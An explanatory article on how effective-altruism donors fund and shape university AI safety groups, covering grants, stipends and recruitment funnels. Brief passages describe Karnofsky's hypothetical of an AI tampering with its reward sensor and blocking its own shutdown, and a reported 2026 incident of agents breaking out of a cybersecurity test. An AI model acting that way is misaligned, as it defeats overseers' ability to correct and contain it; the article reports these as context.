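# Effective altruism's campus grants and AI safety outreach: how they work and how they have been criticised

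## Why effective altruists began recruiting for AI safety at universities

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. One of its main causes is AI safety, which is work to prevent harm from AI systems. People in the movement mostly worry about catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Since about 2022, donors linked to EA have paid for student groups, workshops and courses that introduce university students to AI safety and steer some of them into jobs in the field. Supporters see this as a way to staff a field that badly needs people. Critics, some of them inside the movement, worry that a few donors are shaping who works on AI and what those people believe about it.

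### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruism's central idea predates the movement and appears in a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer imagined a child drowning in a shallow pond. He argued that anyone who would ruin an expensive coat to save that child should also be willing to give money to save starving children on the other side of the world. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a student feature in the University of Pennsylvania's 34th Street Magazine, traces the movement back to this essay.

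Decades later, in 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, dates from the same period. Supporters debated the merits of deworming, eye surgery and malaria nets. Some lived on very little and gave away the rest, while others chose higher-paid careers in order to donate the extra money, a practice called "earning to give".

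Hazem Hassan, who runs the EA club at Pennsylvania, explains the method to newcomers by comparing the costs of guide dogs and eye surgery. In 2013 it cost around $40,000 to train one guide dog for a blind American, and less than $20 to pay for an operation that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease. For the price of training one dog, a donor could pay for about 2,000 operations. By the same reasoning, money should go to a problem outside global health if it would do more good there.

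Coefficient Giving, the movement's biggest grantmaker and the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety, turned the reasoning into a rule for choosing causes. Called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and has since helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Coefficient Giving (2025) ranks causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further funding would help). The neglectedness test pushes donors towards odd-sounding causes. *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction on the movement's online forum, acknowledges that problems others ignore are unconventional almost by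 definition, and gives the example of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

AI also came to rank higher on importance, partly because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that far more people could live in the future than are alive now. If those people's interests count, human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone living, and even slightly reducing its probability could do more good than preventing a great deal of malaria. Brian Berkey, a professor at Pennsylvania's Wharton School who read Singer's essay at 18 and was "gripped by it", told 34th Street Magazine that global poverty becomes "a rounding error" on this view. Berkey does not accept the view himself, because he sees a good case for putting people who already exist, and how well they live,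 ahead of bringing more people into being.

One can reject longtermism and still fear AI, because a catastrophe within the next few decades would kill people alive today. Bergal and Zabel, who worked on student grants at Open Philanthropy, observed in 2022 that most people already want to prevent human extinction, "no fancy philosophy needed". The argument then depends mainly on the empirical question of how likely such a catastrophe is and how soon it might happen.

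In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why Open Philanthropy would devote more senior staff time to AI risk that year than to any other cause. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, defining it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he argued that even a modest probability gave the work high expected value, because the stakes were enormous and few others were funding it. His biggest reservation had been whether anyone could do useful work so early, but conversations about open technical problems had eased it.

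Karnofsky worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", with its closest technical advisers and the EA community reinforcing its views. To guard against this, staff requested conversations with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers whom Karnofsky suspected of scepticism declined to talk. The conversations therefore probably understated how much scepticism there was.

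How far AI has displaced the older causes depends on whether one measures emphasis or money. 34th Street Magazine reports that a plurality of the movement's efforts now go to preventing extinction by AI, and that almost all the students now joining are on the AI side. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that runs the movement's main conferences and supports its local groups, including those at universities. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he agreed that AI safety gets the most emphasis but said that global health and development had received much more money for many years. Robinson has a reason to stress the movement's breadth, but both accounts can be true. Students who attend a campus meeting will notice the emphasis on AI before they learn how the movement spends its money.

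### AI safety and AI ethics

Karnofsky's post also shows what the funder meant by AI risk. He singled out misuse, in which an authoritarian government or a terrorist group uses AI to develop some enormously powerful technology, and accidents, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal.

His example of an accident starts with a program that learns to play Atari games. Its designers use the game score as its reward, and it learns whatever moves raise the score. This works well as long as the program can only press buttons. A much more capable system, trained the same way but able to act in the wider world, could raise its reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and by preventing anyone from switching the system off or repairing it. This would achieve the goal its designers specified but would be a terrible solution to the problem they had in mind. Tests might not reveal the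 danger, since the system might behave this way only once it was sophisticated enough to discover how.

AI ethics is a separate body of research and advocacy from AI safety, and centres on harms that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. The two fields overlap, and some people care about both. But the fields compete for attention, and much of the dispute over campus outreach is about which one students hear about first, and from whom.

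Karnofsky explained why he ranked harms closer to the concerns of AI ethics lower, though he did not discuss the field itself. He wrote that job losses and rising inequality would probably come gradually, leaving time to respond. They would also be less extreme than a global catastrophe, and other people were already working on them to some extent. He acknowledged that better computer vision could transform surveillance, but thought most of the cause's importance lay in transformative AI. He added that the dangers he had chosen to focus on did not apply to the AI systems of 2016.

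Open Philanthropy knowingly prioritised preventing a possible future harm over addressing several present ones because of its three criteria. People could disagree with this choice either because they doubt Karnofsky's probabilities or because they accept them but think that injustice already under way should come first.

Students have now read news reports about loss of control over AI, which was a thought experiment in 2016. Kairos, the nonprofit that now funds and mentors most university AI safety groups, reported in 2026 that many applicants to its programmes cited recent developments as the source of their interest. These included Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into a platform where developers share AI models.

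### More money than people

Effective altruism was short of money in its first years. Staff at 80,000 Hours, an EA nonprofit that gives career advice, earned about £15,000 a year at the start, its co-founder Benjamin Todd recalled in the nonprofit's *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. By 2015, Todd thought talent had become scarcer than money. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), he argued that effective altruists kept finding causes that needed money because they had started by asking where to give it. If they had asked what job a talented young person should do, they might have found different causes.

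The essay defines a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. AI safety seemed to fit. Two university research centres had just raised large grants and might not be able to fill their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining good proposals needed. Todd knew of other donors, including billionaires, who would have funded more researchers if they could have found them. Higher salaries would not solve the problem quickly, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested. Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion the next spring and listed "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and other programmes to train more people, among the things Open Philanthropy hoped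 to fund.

Six years later the imbalance looked much larger. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) put the money committed to the movement at around $46 billion and its active members at about 7,400. Todd illustrated the surplus with numbers he called "semi-made-up". In his example, EA donors spend 2% of their fund each year and employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each. With 2,500 members, as in 2015, and a fund of $10 billion, wages cost $75 million a year and $200 million is available, which leaves a surplus of $125 million. With 7,500 members and $50 billion, roughly the position in 2021, wages rise to $225 million and the available money to $1 billion, so the surplus grows to $775 million a year.

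These figures deserve some suspicion. Todd said he had estimated most of them off the top of his head and that the $46 billion could easily be wrong by $10 billion. As a careers adviser, he also has an interest in concluding that the world is short of people to do the work.

Todd acknowledged that donors could spend the surplus on outsiders, for instance by funding academic research. But he thought they would then miss some especially good opportunities, the ones best suited to people who "deeply share the EA mindset". The shortage was therefore partly a shortage of people whom the donors would trust with the work. Training like-minded students is one remedy, and hiring established experts with other views would be another. Much of the later argument about whether the outreach narrows the field starts from this choice.

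80,000 Hours came to regret the slogan and later clarified its position, saying that problem areas lack specific skills and are rarely short of "talent" in general. Experience has supported this view. By April 2026, Kairos had concluded that the supply of researchers had grown enormously and that AI safety now most lacked generalists, the non-technical people who can run projects and organisations.

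Universities were an obvious place to look for recruits, since EA had spread through them in the 2010s (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) support hundreds of student and city groups. Before 2022, CEA also ran the main programme for funding the organisers of university groups, who are usually students themselves.

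### FTX and the separate AI safety groups

Todd attributed $16.5 billion of the $46 billion, more than a third, to the team behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he intended to donate most of his fortune, with a focus on safeguarding the future. Todd also warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried founded, funded the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme in Berkeley for 100 teenagers chosen from more than 4,000 applicants. The fellowship included scholarships of up to $50,000. AI alignment researchers taught one of the classes, and at least two alumni now do AI safety research.

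Open Philanthropy began supporting student groups directly in August 2022, when Bergal and Zabel announced new fellowships for organisers and said they wanted to fund groups devoted to AI safety and other single subjects, alongside EA groups. Zabel wrote that most people already working on these problems had come to them through EA's philosophy, so that route felt natural to them. But someone starting afresh with evidence that dangerous AI might be close, Zabel argued, would simply tell likely recruits about AI rather than teach students moral philosophy first. A direct approach could also reach students who disliked EA or weren't interested in the rest of it. Bergal and Zabel named the Harvard AI Safety Team as a promising early example.

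Effective altruists also considered appearances. Generous pay for a student organiser looks less strange in AI safety than in EA, because people associate AI safety with the technology industry, where high pay is common, and EA with thrift and help for the global poor.

FTX collapsed three months later, in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The movement lost one of its two largest sources of money and the man who had been its public face. Open Philanthropy had already made its case for separate AI safety groups while FTX still appeared solvent, so the groups do not appear to be EA renamed to escape the scandal, although the scandal did make the separation more attractive.

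There is a little evidence of how students responded. In a thread that began with *How Well Are University Groups Doing Post-FTX?* (Leong, 2024), the Dutch organiser James Herbert reported that about 291 people had completed EA introductory fellowships at universities in the Netherlands in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. (An introductory fellowship is a weekly reading and discussion course, usually unpaid.) Organisers told Herbert that students were far less interested in EA programmes but very interested in AI safety ones. These are approximate figures from one small country, and FTX may not explain the whole drop, because ChatGPT appeared in the same month that FTX collapsed and gave students another reason to think about AI. At Pennsylvania, the EA group died out. When Hassan arrived, its online chat was deserted and the last organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI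 safety".

EA groups and AI safety groups are now funded through separate organisations. Open Philanthropy returned the funding of EA groups to CEA. Then in July 2025 it closed its remaining university programme and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, which had started a year earlier to bring more talent into the field. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the new arrangement, which combines money for organisers with mentorship. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, still funds the AI safety groups through Kairos, to which it has committed $50 million over two years. The number of organisers in Kairos's programme has risen from 15 a semester to more than 100.

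EA groups have also partly recovered. Li, McCurdy and colleagues report in *CEA is growing again* that 25% more people engaged with CEA's programmes in 2025, and Hassan has revived the club at Pennsylvania. But students can now get into AI safety without going through EA. At the University of Virginia, the Virginia AI Security Initiative began autumn 2026 with a free dinner and two introductory fellowships, one on AI safety and one on AI policy. Its home page opens with the risks of advanced AI and the need for more people to work on them.

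## How the grants to student groups work

Most of the money for campus groups comes from Coefficient Giving, but the organisation that distributes it to students and the things it pays for have changed several times. Between 2022 and 2024, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered to pay undergraduates for the hours they spent running clubs. Most undergraduate organisers are now volunteers again.

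### CEA's grants before 2022

Since 2018, CEA's Community Building Grants have paid people to lead EA groups as a job, mostly in cities and countries. Until 2022, one branch of the programme served universities that CEA called "focus universities", including Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. In autumn 2021, CEA launched a Campus Specialist programme at these universities because group leaders had said they would consider organising full-time if the job offered better management and more security. Newer groups could join the University Group Accelerator Program, which provided some money and guidance, and any group could ask CEA to cover costs such as food.

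When CEA closed its focus-university branch in 2022, it reported that its staff had evaluated more than 50 funding applications and hosted 125 people at retreats in roughly the second half of 2021. By its own estimate, this work had produced at least 10 part-time organisers at top universities who would not otherwise have been organising.

In a January 2022 survey by CEA, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated its services lower than those of other organisations, at an average of 4.2 out of 7 against 5.1. The comparison is rough, because CEA had divided its own services into 13 items and everyone else's into 8, and had aimed some of its retreats at less experienced people. Still, CEA staff had also noticed that their weekly management calls helped less than they had hoped. CEA decided to concentrate on newer student groups and on cities and countries. It directed university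 organisers to Open Philanthropy if they wanted to be paid.

CEA also worried that it seemed to "own" campus groups and had discouraged others from experimenting. In the short run, though, its exit left students with fewer places to ask for money. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pools donations for projects that support the movement, also stopped paying student organisers in August 2022. *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* explains that the fund's managers had too little time to think about campus strategy and that Open Philanthropy had more.

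The fund had been approving just under 85% of applications from university groups, compared with about 68% at Open Philanthropy, and the fund's managers thought Open Philanthropy's stricter standard was probably right. But students who wanted to be paid for organising now had, in practice, only one funder to apply to. The managers saw a drawback in leaving so many decisions to one funder, because its mistakes would affect groups everywhere.

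### The University Organizer Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship paid people to run student groups, whether or not they were students. CEA's earlier scheme had served EA groups at selected universities, but the fellowship was open to organisers at any university in the world. People could apply before they had chosen a university. Their groups could focus on EA, AI safety, existential risk, rationality or forecasting.

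Open Philanthropy at first advertised organisers' pay as full-time salaries. In the United States, undergraduates would receive $45,000 to $80,000 a year and other organisers $60,000 to $95,000. In Britain, undergraduates would receive £31,800 to £47,800 and other organisers £35,800 to £55,900. Full-time organisers in the United States also got $14,050 a year towards health insurance and the tax on that payment. Groups could also ask for expenses, commonly between $2,000 and $40,000 a year.

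After some readers misunderstood the salaries, Asya Bergal, who posts on the EA Forum as abergal, explained that undergraduates were not expected to organise for 40 hours a week. Most grants were for 15 hours a week or fewer, and organisers received the matching fraction of the full-time salary. For an American undergraduate, the pay works out at about $22 to $38 an hour. Bergal encouraged anyone who organised for more than five hours a semester to consider applying, including people who would have done the work for nothing. Any number of organisers in one group could receive money.

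Open Philanthropy later quoted part-time pay by the hour and lowered the top of the range. By December 2024, it was offering American undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour and other part-time organisers $25 to $32. Full-time organisers started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, with up to 25% more for work that required technical expertise in AI or another field. Someone running an AI safety group full-time could therefore earn more than someone running an EA group.

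Fellows were neither employees nor contractors, despite the hourly rates. Open Philanthropy based each stipend on the hours the applicant expected to work, and generally paid it as a lump sum. Fellows could spend up to a tenth of their paid time on learning, for instance by reading papers on interpreting what happens inside a language model.

Applicants described their background, the hours they planned to work and what they would do for the group. Those who passed a first screening might have an interview or answer further questions in writing or on video. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within six weeks. In 2022, one of five staff members took the lead on each application. That person generally consulted references or advisers, such as other Open Philanthropy staff or organisations it worked closely with, and relied heavily on their assessments. This probably helped applicants whom people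 in the network already knew.

Bergal cared most about whether organisers were "truth-seeking and open-minded" and whether they understood their subject, or at least knew the limits of their understanding. Organisers also had to care about their group and have enough social skill not to put people off. Being outgoing or ambitious was a bonus, although Bergal saw a danger in ambitious organisers who understood the ideas poorly, because they could misrepresent those ideas to more people.

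Open Philanthropy relaxed the standards in some cases. An organiser whose understanding fell short could still get money if stronger co-organisers wanted to work with them, or if the job was mainly logistics. Open Philanthropy was also more lenient in places far from any EA hub, where a better candidate might not appear for years.

Zabel was open about wanting organisers who shared the funder's goals, so applicants' convictions counted as well as their competence. In principle, Open Philanthropy was "funding work, not feelings" and did not mind if someone organised for the money. But organisers' achievements were hard to measure, and the staff had little time to check them. Zabel thought that people who believed in the goals were more likely to stay focused and less likely to leave for a better offer or turn the group to another purpose.

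Bergal and Zabel reported that by August 2022, Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 (60%) of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly. The 68% that the infrastructure fund quoted is from slightly later. On either figure, Open Philanthropy offered money to most applicants despite its high standards.

The programme was small by Open Philanthropy's standards. *University Organizer Fellowship*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's grants database, lists about $7.58 million in payments to fellows between 2022 and mid-2025. The fellows worked at more than 100 universities and with a few city groups, so the funding averaged roughly $60,000 per university or city group over the whole period. The total includes money for EA groups, so it overstates what Open Philanthropy spent on student AI safety groups through the fellowship. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university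 group funding*, wrote that AI safety groups received the vast majority of the money that did not go to EA groups, but gave no amounts.

### The Century Fellowship

Open Philanthropy launched the Century Fellowship alongside the organiser fellowship, but for far fewer people. Fellows received at least $100,000 a year for two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*. They also got $10,000 a year for personal development and productivity, money to travel to conferences and, in the United States, the same health insurance payment as full-time organisers. Fellows who supported student groups automatically received another $100,000 a year for the groups' expenses. Fellows could also seek money to start an organisation and hire the equivalent of up to five full-time collaborators.

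People of any nationality could apply, but they had to work on the fellowship full-time, which ruled out most undergraduates. Open Philanthropy looked for people near the start of a career, or newly changing direction, who were able, ambitious and committed to working on problems that affect the long-term future. It gave more weight to the person than to the plan, so applicants did not need a particular project, and fellows could drop the one they had proposed. Fellows who lost interest in the programme's goals could leave with three more months of funding.

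There were eight fellows in 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* puts the cost at $1,889,027 over two years. One of the eight, Ashley Lin, was funded by the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme for teenagers that she had co-founded. If the total covers only the other seven, the average cost was about $135,000 per fellow per year. The total is a quarter of what Open Philanthropy gave to all its university organisers between 2022 and 2025.

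At least three of the fellows had run EA groups at universities and were working on AI safety outreach. Julia Karbing, who had led EA Oxford, was starting the AI Safety Hub. Kuhan Jeyapragasan had run Stanford's group and was working on AI safety, existential risk and EA programmes for universities in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Olivia Jimenez, formerly of Columbia's group, had been doing outreach at technical universities and running workshops on AI alignment. Other fellows went into research. Hjalmar Wijk, for example, joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

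In 2022, Bergal was unsure how many fellows would turn out to be organisers, researchers or entrepreneurs. Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications in September 2023, after concluding that nearly all grants should be shorter or tied to specific activities. It said the decision had little to do with recent changes in available funding.

### The end of undergraduate stipends

In December 2024, Rose announced two changes to the organiser fellowship. From the new year, EA groups would apply for money to CEA instead of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would also stop accepting new applications for undergraduate stipends, whatever the group's subject. Organisers who already had stipends could generally keep them until the end of the academic year.

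Rose called the second decision "tough and non-obvious". Open Philanthropy's surveys had found that stipends led organisers to work more hours, but that other students often had a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends. The announcement originally ended stipends for all students, but in January 2025 Rose corrected it to exempt graduate students organising groups outside EA, because their time was more valuable on average and their pay looked less unusual.

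For about the next six months, Open Philanthropy continued to fund AI safety groups under the new rules. It still offered American graduate students $25 to $32 an hour. It now described the usual request for group expenses as $2,000 to $10,000 a year, although some larger groups needed more. The upper figure had previously been $40,000, and some of the drop may reflect the departure of EA groups.

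### What CEA offers EA groups now

CEA took back responsibility for the EA groups but did not take on the stipends. CEA (2024) said it would cover expenses and keep paying two full-time university organisers, whose funding it had taken over from Open Philanthropy that summer. It thought paying part-time organisers could be worthwhile and promised to study the question, but it was not setting up a system to pay them, partly because it was short of staff.

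An organiser named Weronika replied that a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy had been a "game changer", because studying, working and running a group alone would have been too much. Another reader suspected that few organisers had applied because they needed the money. CEA did not know how many groups depended on it.

Open Philanthropy let groups spend expense money flexibly, whereas CEA sets amounts for particular items, such as $150 a person for a retreat. Payments stopped for June and July 2025 and resumed in August. To get a Group Support Grant, an organiser has an interview and then submits a budget (CEA, 2025). If CEA approves it, the organiser completes background checks and signs a grant agreement. Most of the money goes on snacks, books and rooms. CEA thought too few groups had applied in the past.

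CEA's other help for students is mainly advice. Its semester-long Organizer Support Program includes workshops and at least three meetings with an experienced mentor. CEA counted 189 participants from 34 countries in roughly the first ten months of 2024. The programme now also accepts city and national groups, and CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* gives a total of more than 600 organisers in 43 countries.

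Community Building Grants still exist, but they no longer have much to do with universities. *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (Naomi N, 2026) lists 11 recipients: ten city or national EA groups and AI Safety India. The programme accepts no new applicants. Coefficient Giving supplies the money, and during 2026 CEA planned to move the grant decisions to EA Funds, the grantmaking organisation it absorbed in 2025. CEA also ended most of the coaching and events that came with the grants, because it had concluded that the great majority of the programme's effect came from the money.

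### Kairos and the Pathfinder Fellowship

Open Philanthropy reached nearly the opposite conclusion about student AI safety groups. When it closed its university programme in July 2025, it said that organisers had benefited from more active support than it could give, and that Kairos was better placed to give it. The two judgements can both be right, because Community Building Grants go to professionals, many of whom have run groups for years, while a student organiser may be starting a club for the first time and may graduate soon after learning how to run it.

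Kairos created the Pathfinder Fellowship by combining its existing mentoring scheme for AI safety organisers, the Fieldbuilder Support Program, with Open Philanthropy's funding. It said that groups would receive about as much money as before. Kairos first gives each group $500. The organisers then draft a budget with their mentor's help, and Kairos uses it to decide on longer-term funding. The money can pay for food, speakers, rooms or the computing power that technical projects need. Undergraduates receive nothing for their time, but some graduate students may get a stipend.

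Open Philanthropy paid group expenses into an organiser's bank account. Kairos instead works with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that serves as the legal entity for groups without their own. Most groups need this arrangement because being an official university club does not make them a legal entity. Organisers spend from a card with a fixed limit, which simplifies their taxes and lets Kairos and BERI see where the money goes. Groups registered as legal entities receive ordinary grants.

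To become a fellow, a student must help lead an AI safety group or plan to found one. Fellows can live anywhere. Topaz wrote in the call for applications that they should know enough "to explain core AI risk concerns to a beginner". Groups may focus on technical research, policy, security or the welfare of AI systems.

The application form takes about an hour, according to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026). Applicants write some answers and record two more, and Kairos makes most decisions without speaking to them. For autumn 2026, it allowed six days between the deadline and its decisions, while Open Philanthropy had aimed for six weeks.

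Mentors have usually organised a university group for at least a year. They hold three weekly one-hour calls with a new fellow, then talk less often, according to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*. Many have worked at AI safety organisations and also give career advice. Kairos describes the programme as preparing both organisers and their group members for careers in AI safety.

Experienced organisers can skip the mentoring and apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant. They submit a budget for the coming semester or year, and Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants* promises an answer within a month. The spring 2026 form, Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, asks whether Kairos may share the applicant's details with organisations that are recruiting. Applicants can refuse without harming their chances, but the question shows that Kairos treats grant applications partly as a way to find future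 staff for the field.

### One organiser's money in 2022 and now

Suppose an American undergraduate spends ten hours a week running an AI safety group over a 30-week academic year, or 300 hours in total. In 2022, Open Philanthropy would have paid the student a share of a salary in its full-time range, in proportion to those hours. Today the same student would receive no personal payment.

| Rules in force | Stipend for 300 hours | Usual group expenses | How the money arrives |
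|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | About $6,500 to $11,500 | $2,000 to $40,000 a year | Payment to the organiser |
| December 2024 | $6,300 to $8,100 | $2,000 to $40,000 a year | Payment to the organiser |
| January to July 2025 | None | $2,000 to $10,000 a year | Payment to the organiser |
| Since July 2025 | None | $500 at first, then an agreed budget | Card with a spending limit |

Three undergraduates working these hours in 2022 could together have received between $19,500 and $34,600 in stipends, far more than a small club would spend on food and books. They would now do the same work unpaid and share a card for the club's costs.

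Graduate students might still be paid, though Kairos says only that "select" graduate organisers may receive a stipend. Its spring 2026 form asks how many graduate students will spend at least 15 hours a week supporting the group, not counting their own research, so 15 hours may be the threshold. For 15 hours a week over the same 30 weeks, the 2022 salary range implied about $13,000 to $20,600, and the hourly rates of early 2025 came to between $11,250 and $14,400.

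### Kairos's budget

Kairos depended on Open Philanthropy before it took over the student groups. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project* records a grant of $886,285 for advising, workshops and mentorship for AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's entry of the same name, part of an online database of grants, dates that grant to October 2024 and also lists $195,000 for general support in June 2025, the month before the handover. Coefficient Giving committed far more in 2026. Its $50 million is more than six times what the entire University Organizer Fellowship had paid out since 2022.

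Little of that money is likely to go towards student groups' expenses. Kairos also runs a large research mentoring programme, a residency for people in non-technical roles and a series of career workshops, and it plans to help found new organisations. In its announcement, Kairos did not say how it would divide the $50 million among them.

The size of the fellowship allows a rough estimate of the groups' spending. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. If the 100 or more organisers it now supports each semester are similarly spread out, they come from about 80 universities. At the $2,000 to $10,000 a year that was usual in early 2025, their groups would spend between $160,000 and $800,000 a year, out of an average budget of $25 million. Support Grants and a few expensive groups would raise the figure, but student clubs cost little to run when their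 organisers are unpaid.

Staff cost much more. Kairos had three employees in January 2026, has since grown to 12, and aims to reach 18 by the end of the year. Kairos (2026) advertised senior jobs at $140,000 to $195,000, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. One of these jobs is to lead a new team for student groups. The team will pay regional organisers to look after several groups each, and will arrange for organisers to stay with groups elsewhere and learn from them. It may therefore be easier to make a living from campus organising across a region than at a single university. One reader of the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too many new projects at once.

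Kairos is also paying people to start groups where none exists. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which it funds, found that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. Under Open Philanthropy's fellowship, students or would-be organisers had to apply, whereas the initiative's staff look for capable students who have never thought of founding a group and try to persuade them to start one. The staff recognise that such students are often too busy, a problem that a stipend might once have eased. They plan to do some of the early organising themselves or send volunteers from groups at other universities.

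## How student groups find, teach and select members

Most student AI safety groups advertise to as many students as they can, teach those who respond in small reading groups, and then concentrate on the few who seem likely to make a career of AI safety. Gabriel Mukobi, then a computer science student at Stanford, described each stage in *The Tree of Life* (2022) while preparing to launch Stanford AI Alignment. He acknowledged that much of his plan was guesswork, and in June 2023 he added a note that the group's first year had diverged significantly from parts of it. Other groups have since published accounts of the same stages, some with numbers.

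### Stanford's plan

Stanford AI Alignment grew out of the university's EA club. The club's organisers had been running more and more AI events, and an email advertising a dinner with an alignment speaker brought in students they had never met. Some of these students already knew about the club's introductory EA fellowship and had decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some club members complained that the club seemed to be only about AI. In spring 2022, the organisers moved most of the AI activities into a separate group, which could recruit students without bringing up EA. The two groups stayed close, and Mukobi was at one point co-president of both.

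Mukobi assumed that many talented students were not working on alignment simply because nobody had told them about it. He drew his plan as a tree. The soil was all the students the group might reach, and the roots were reading groups that would "funnel" interested students upwards. The trunk was a period of training for a smaller core, and the branches connected that core to people already working in the field.

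Mukobi calculated that an organiser with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students, hold five half-hour conversations with core members and run one event. Four such organisers could teach 64 students at a time and look after 20 core members. He advised newer communities against trying this approach unless they had an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers.

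### The first email

In September 2022, Mukobi emailed Stanford's student mailing lists to advertise a for-credit, student-led seminar on AI safety. According to a Washington Post report that the Anchorage Daily News carried in July 2023, the email said that AI with human values could bring a world without disease or poverty, but failure could mean "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". The email did not mention EA or longtermism. Anyone who attended a 30-minute introduction would get free bubble tea.

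In Mukobi's plan for the introductory session, organisers would show a talk of about 20 minutes on the main ideas, lead a discussion, explain that the field needed people with many kinds of skill, and ask everyone to sign up for a reading group by leaving a name and email address. He wanted all this to happen in the first two weeks of term, before students had filled their timetables. Organisers would also write to clubs for AI, policy and entrepreneurship, and ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes.

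In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv (2025) reported that Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reached students most effectively for the effort involved by emailing those on particular degrees, followed by campus display screens and word of mouth. They recommended the year's first club fair for meeting first-year students, who often haven't settled on a career and can help run the group for several years if they stay. The group also designed an AI safety track for the university's main AI hackathon, a short programming contest. About half of those who submitted work to the track later joined the introductory fellowship or became active members, although people who chose it were presumably already interested in AI safety.

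Mukobi was more cautious about professors. He proposed to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because he feared for the group's reputation among academics who thought alignment was not worth working on. The newspaper report quoted the proposal without its qualifications. Mukobi still intended to ask such professors if he could speak briefly to their classes, and he meant to hold back only until the group had a stronger reputation, or perhaps until alignment researchers and the rest of the profession were less divided. Even so, he planned to approach students before approaching the academics best able to tell them what was wrong with the argument.

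The group had some ties to the faculty through its sponsor, the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who has studied nuclear war and climate change, had launched the initiative with more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Edwards doubted that AI could take over the computers it would need to end humanity, and thought humans would stay "in the loop" for another 20 or 30 years. He also worried that the movement's online forums had become "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

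By 2025, Georgia Tech's organisers were seeking out faculty because they had long been unable to find enough people qualified to supervise students' research. They ran a war game about advanced AI for university staff, which attracted senior academics "even if they thought the game conditions were ridiculous", and planned to tell researchers about grants for safety work.

### The reading group

A student who signs up after the introductory talk usually joins a weekly reading group. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* calls its eight-week course the main way people join the group. In 2025, Oxford's student AI safety group, OAISI, advertised a six-week fellowship for cohorts of five to eight, with all the reading done during sessions. Georgia Tech's groups are about the same size and meet for 90 minutes a week. Many groups adapt their readings from a few shared syllabuses.

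Mukobi expected many students to leave at this stage and did not mind losing those who found they did not want to work on AI safety. But he wanted to keep promising students who might drop out because they were busy or bored, or felt they did not belong. Organisers would therefore group students with similar backgrounds, send reminders a day or two before each meeting, and have everyone write a question about the reading in a shared spreadsheet. Course credit presumably helped too. The Anchorage Daily News reported that 100 students had completed Stanford AI Alignment's introductory or intermediate discussions by mid-2023, but did not report how many had started.

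Mukobi's plan let anyone who signed up join a reading group, but some groups now turn students away. Yale's alignment club admitted 25 students to its fellowship in autumn 2025 after receiving "far more applications", according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*. Georgia Tech's group received more than 160 applications in 2024–25 and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, so it had room for at most about 80% of applicants. Its application form, AISI's *AI Safety Fellowship Application*, has questions about technical experience and lists subjects such as statistics and linear algebra. Students in Oxford's group had to be accepted again to continue into the second half of the course, when they specialised in technical work or governance.

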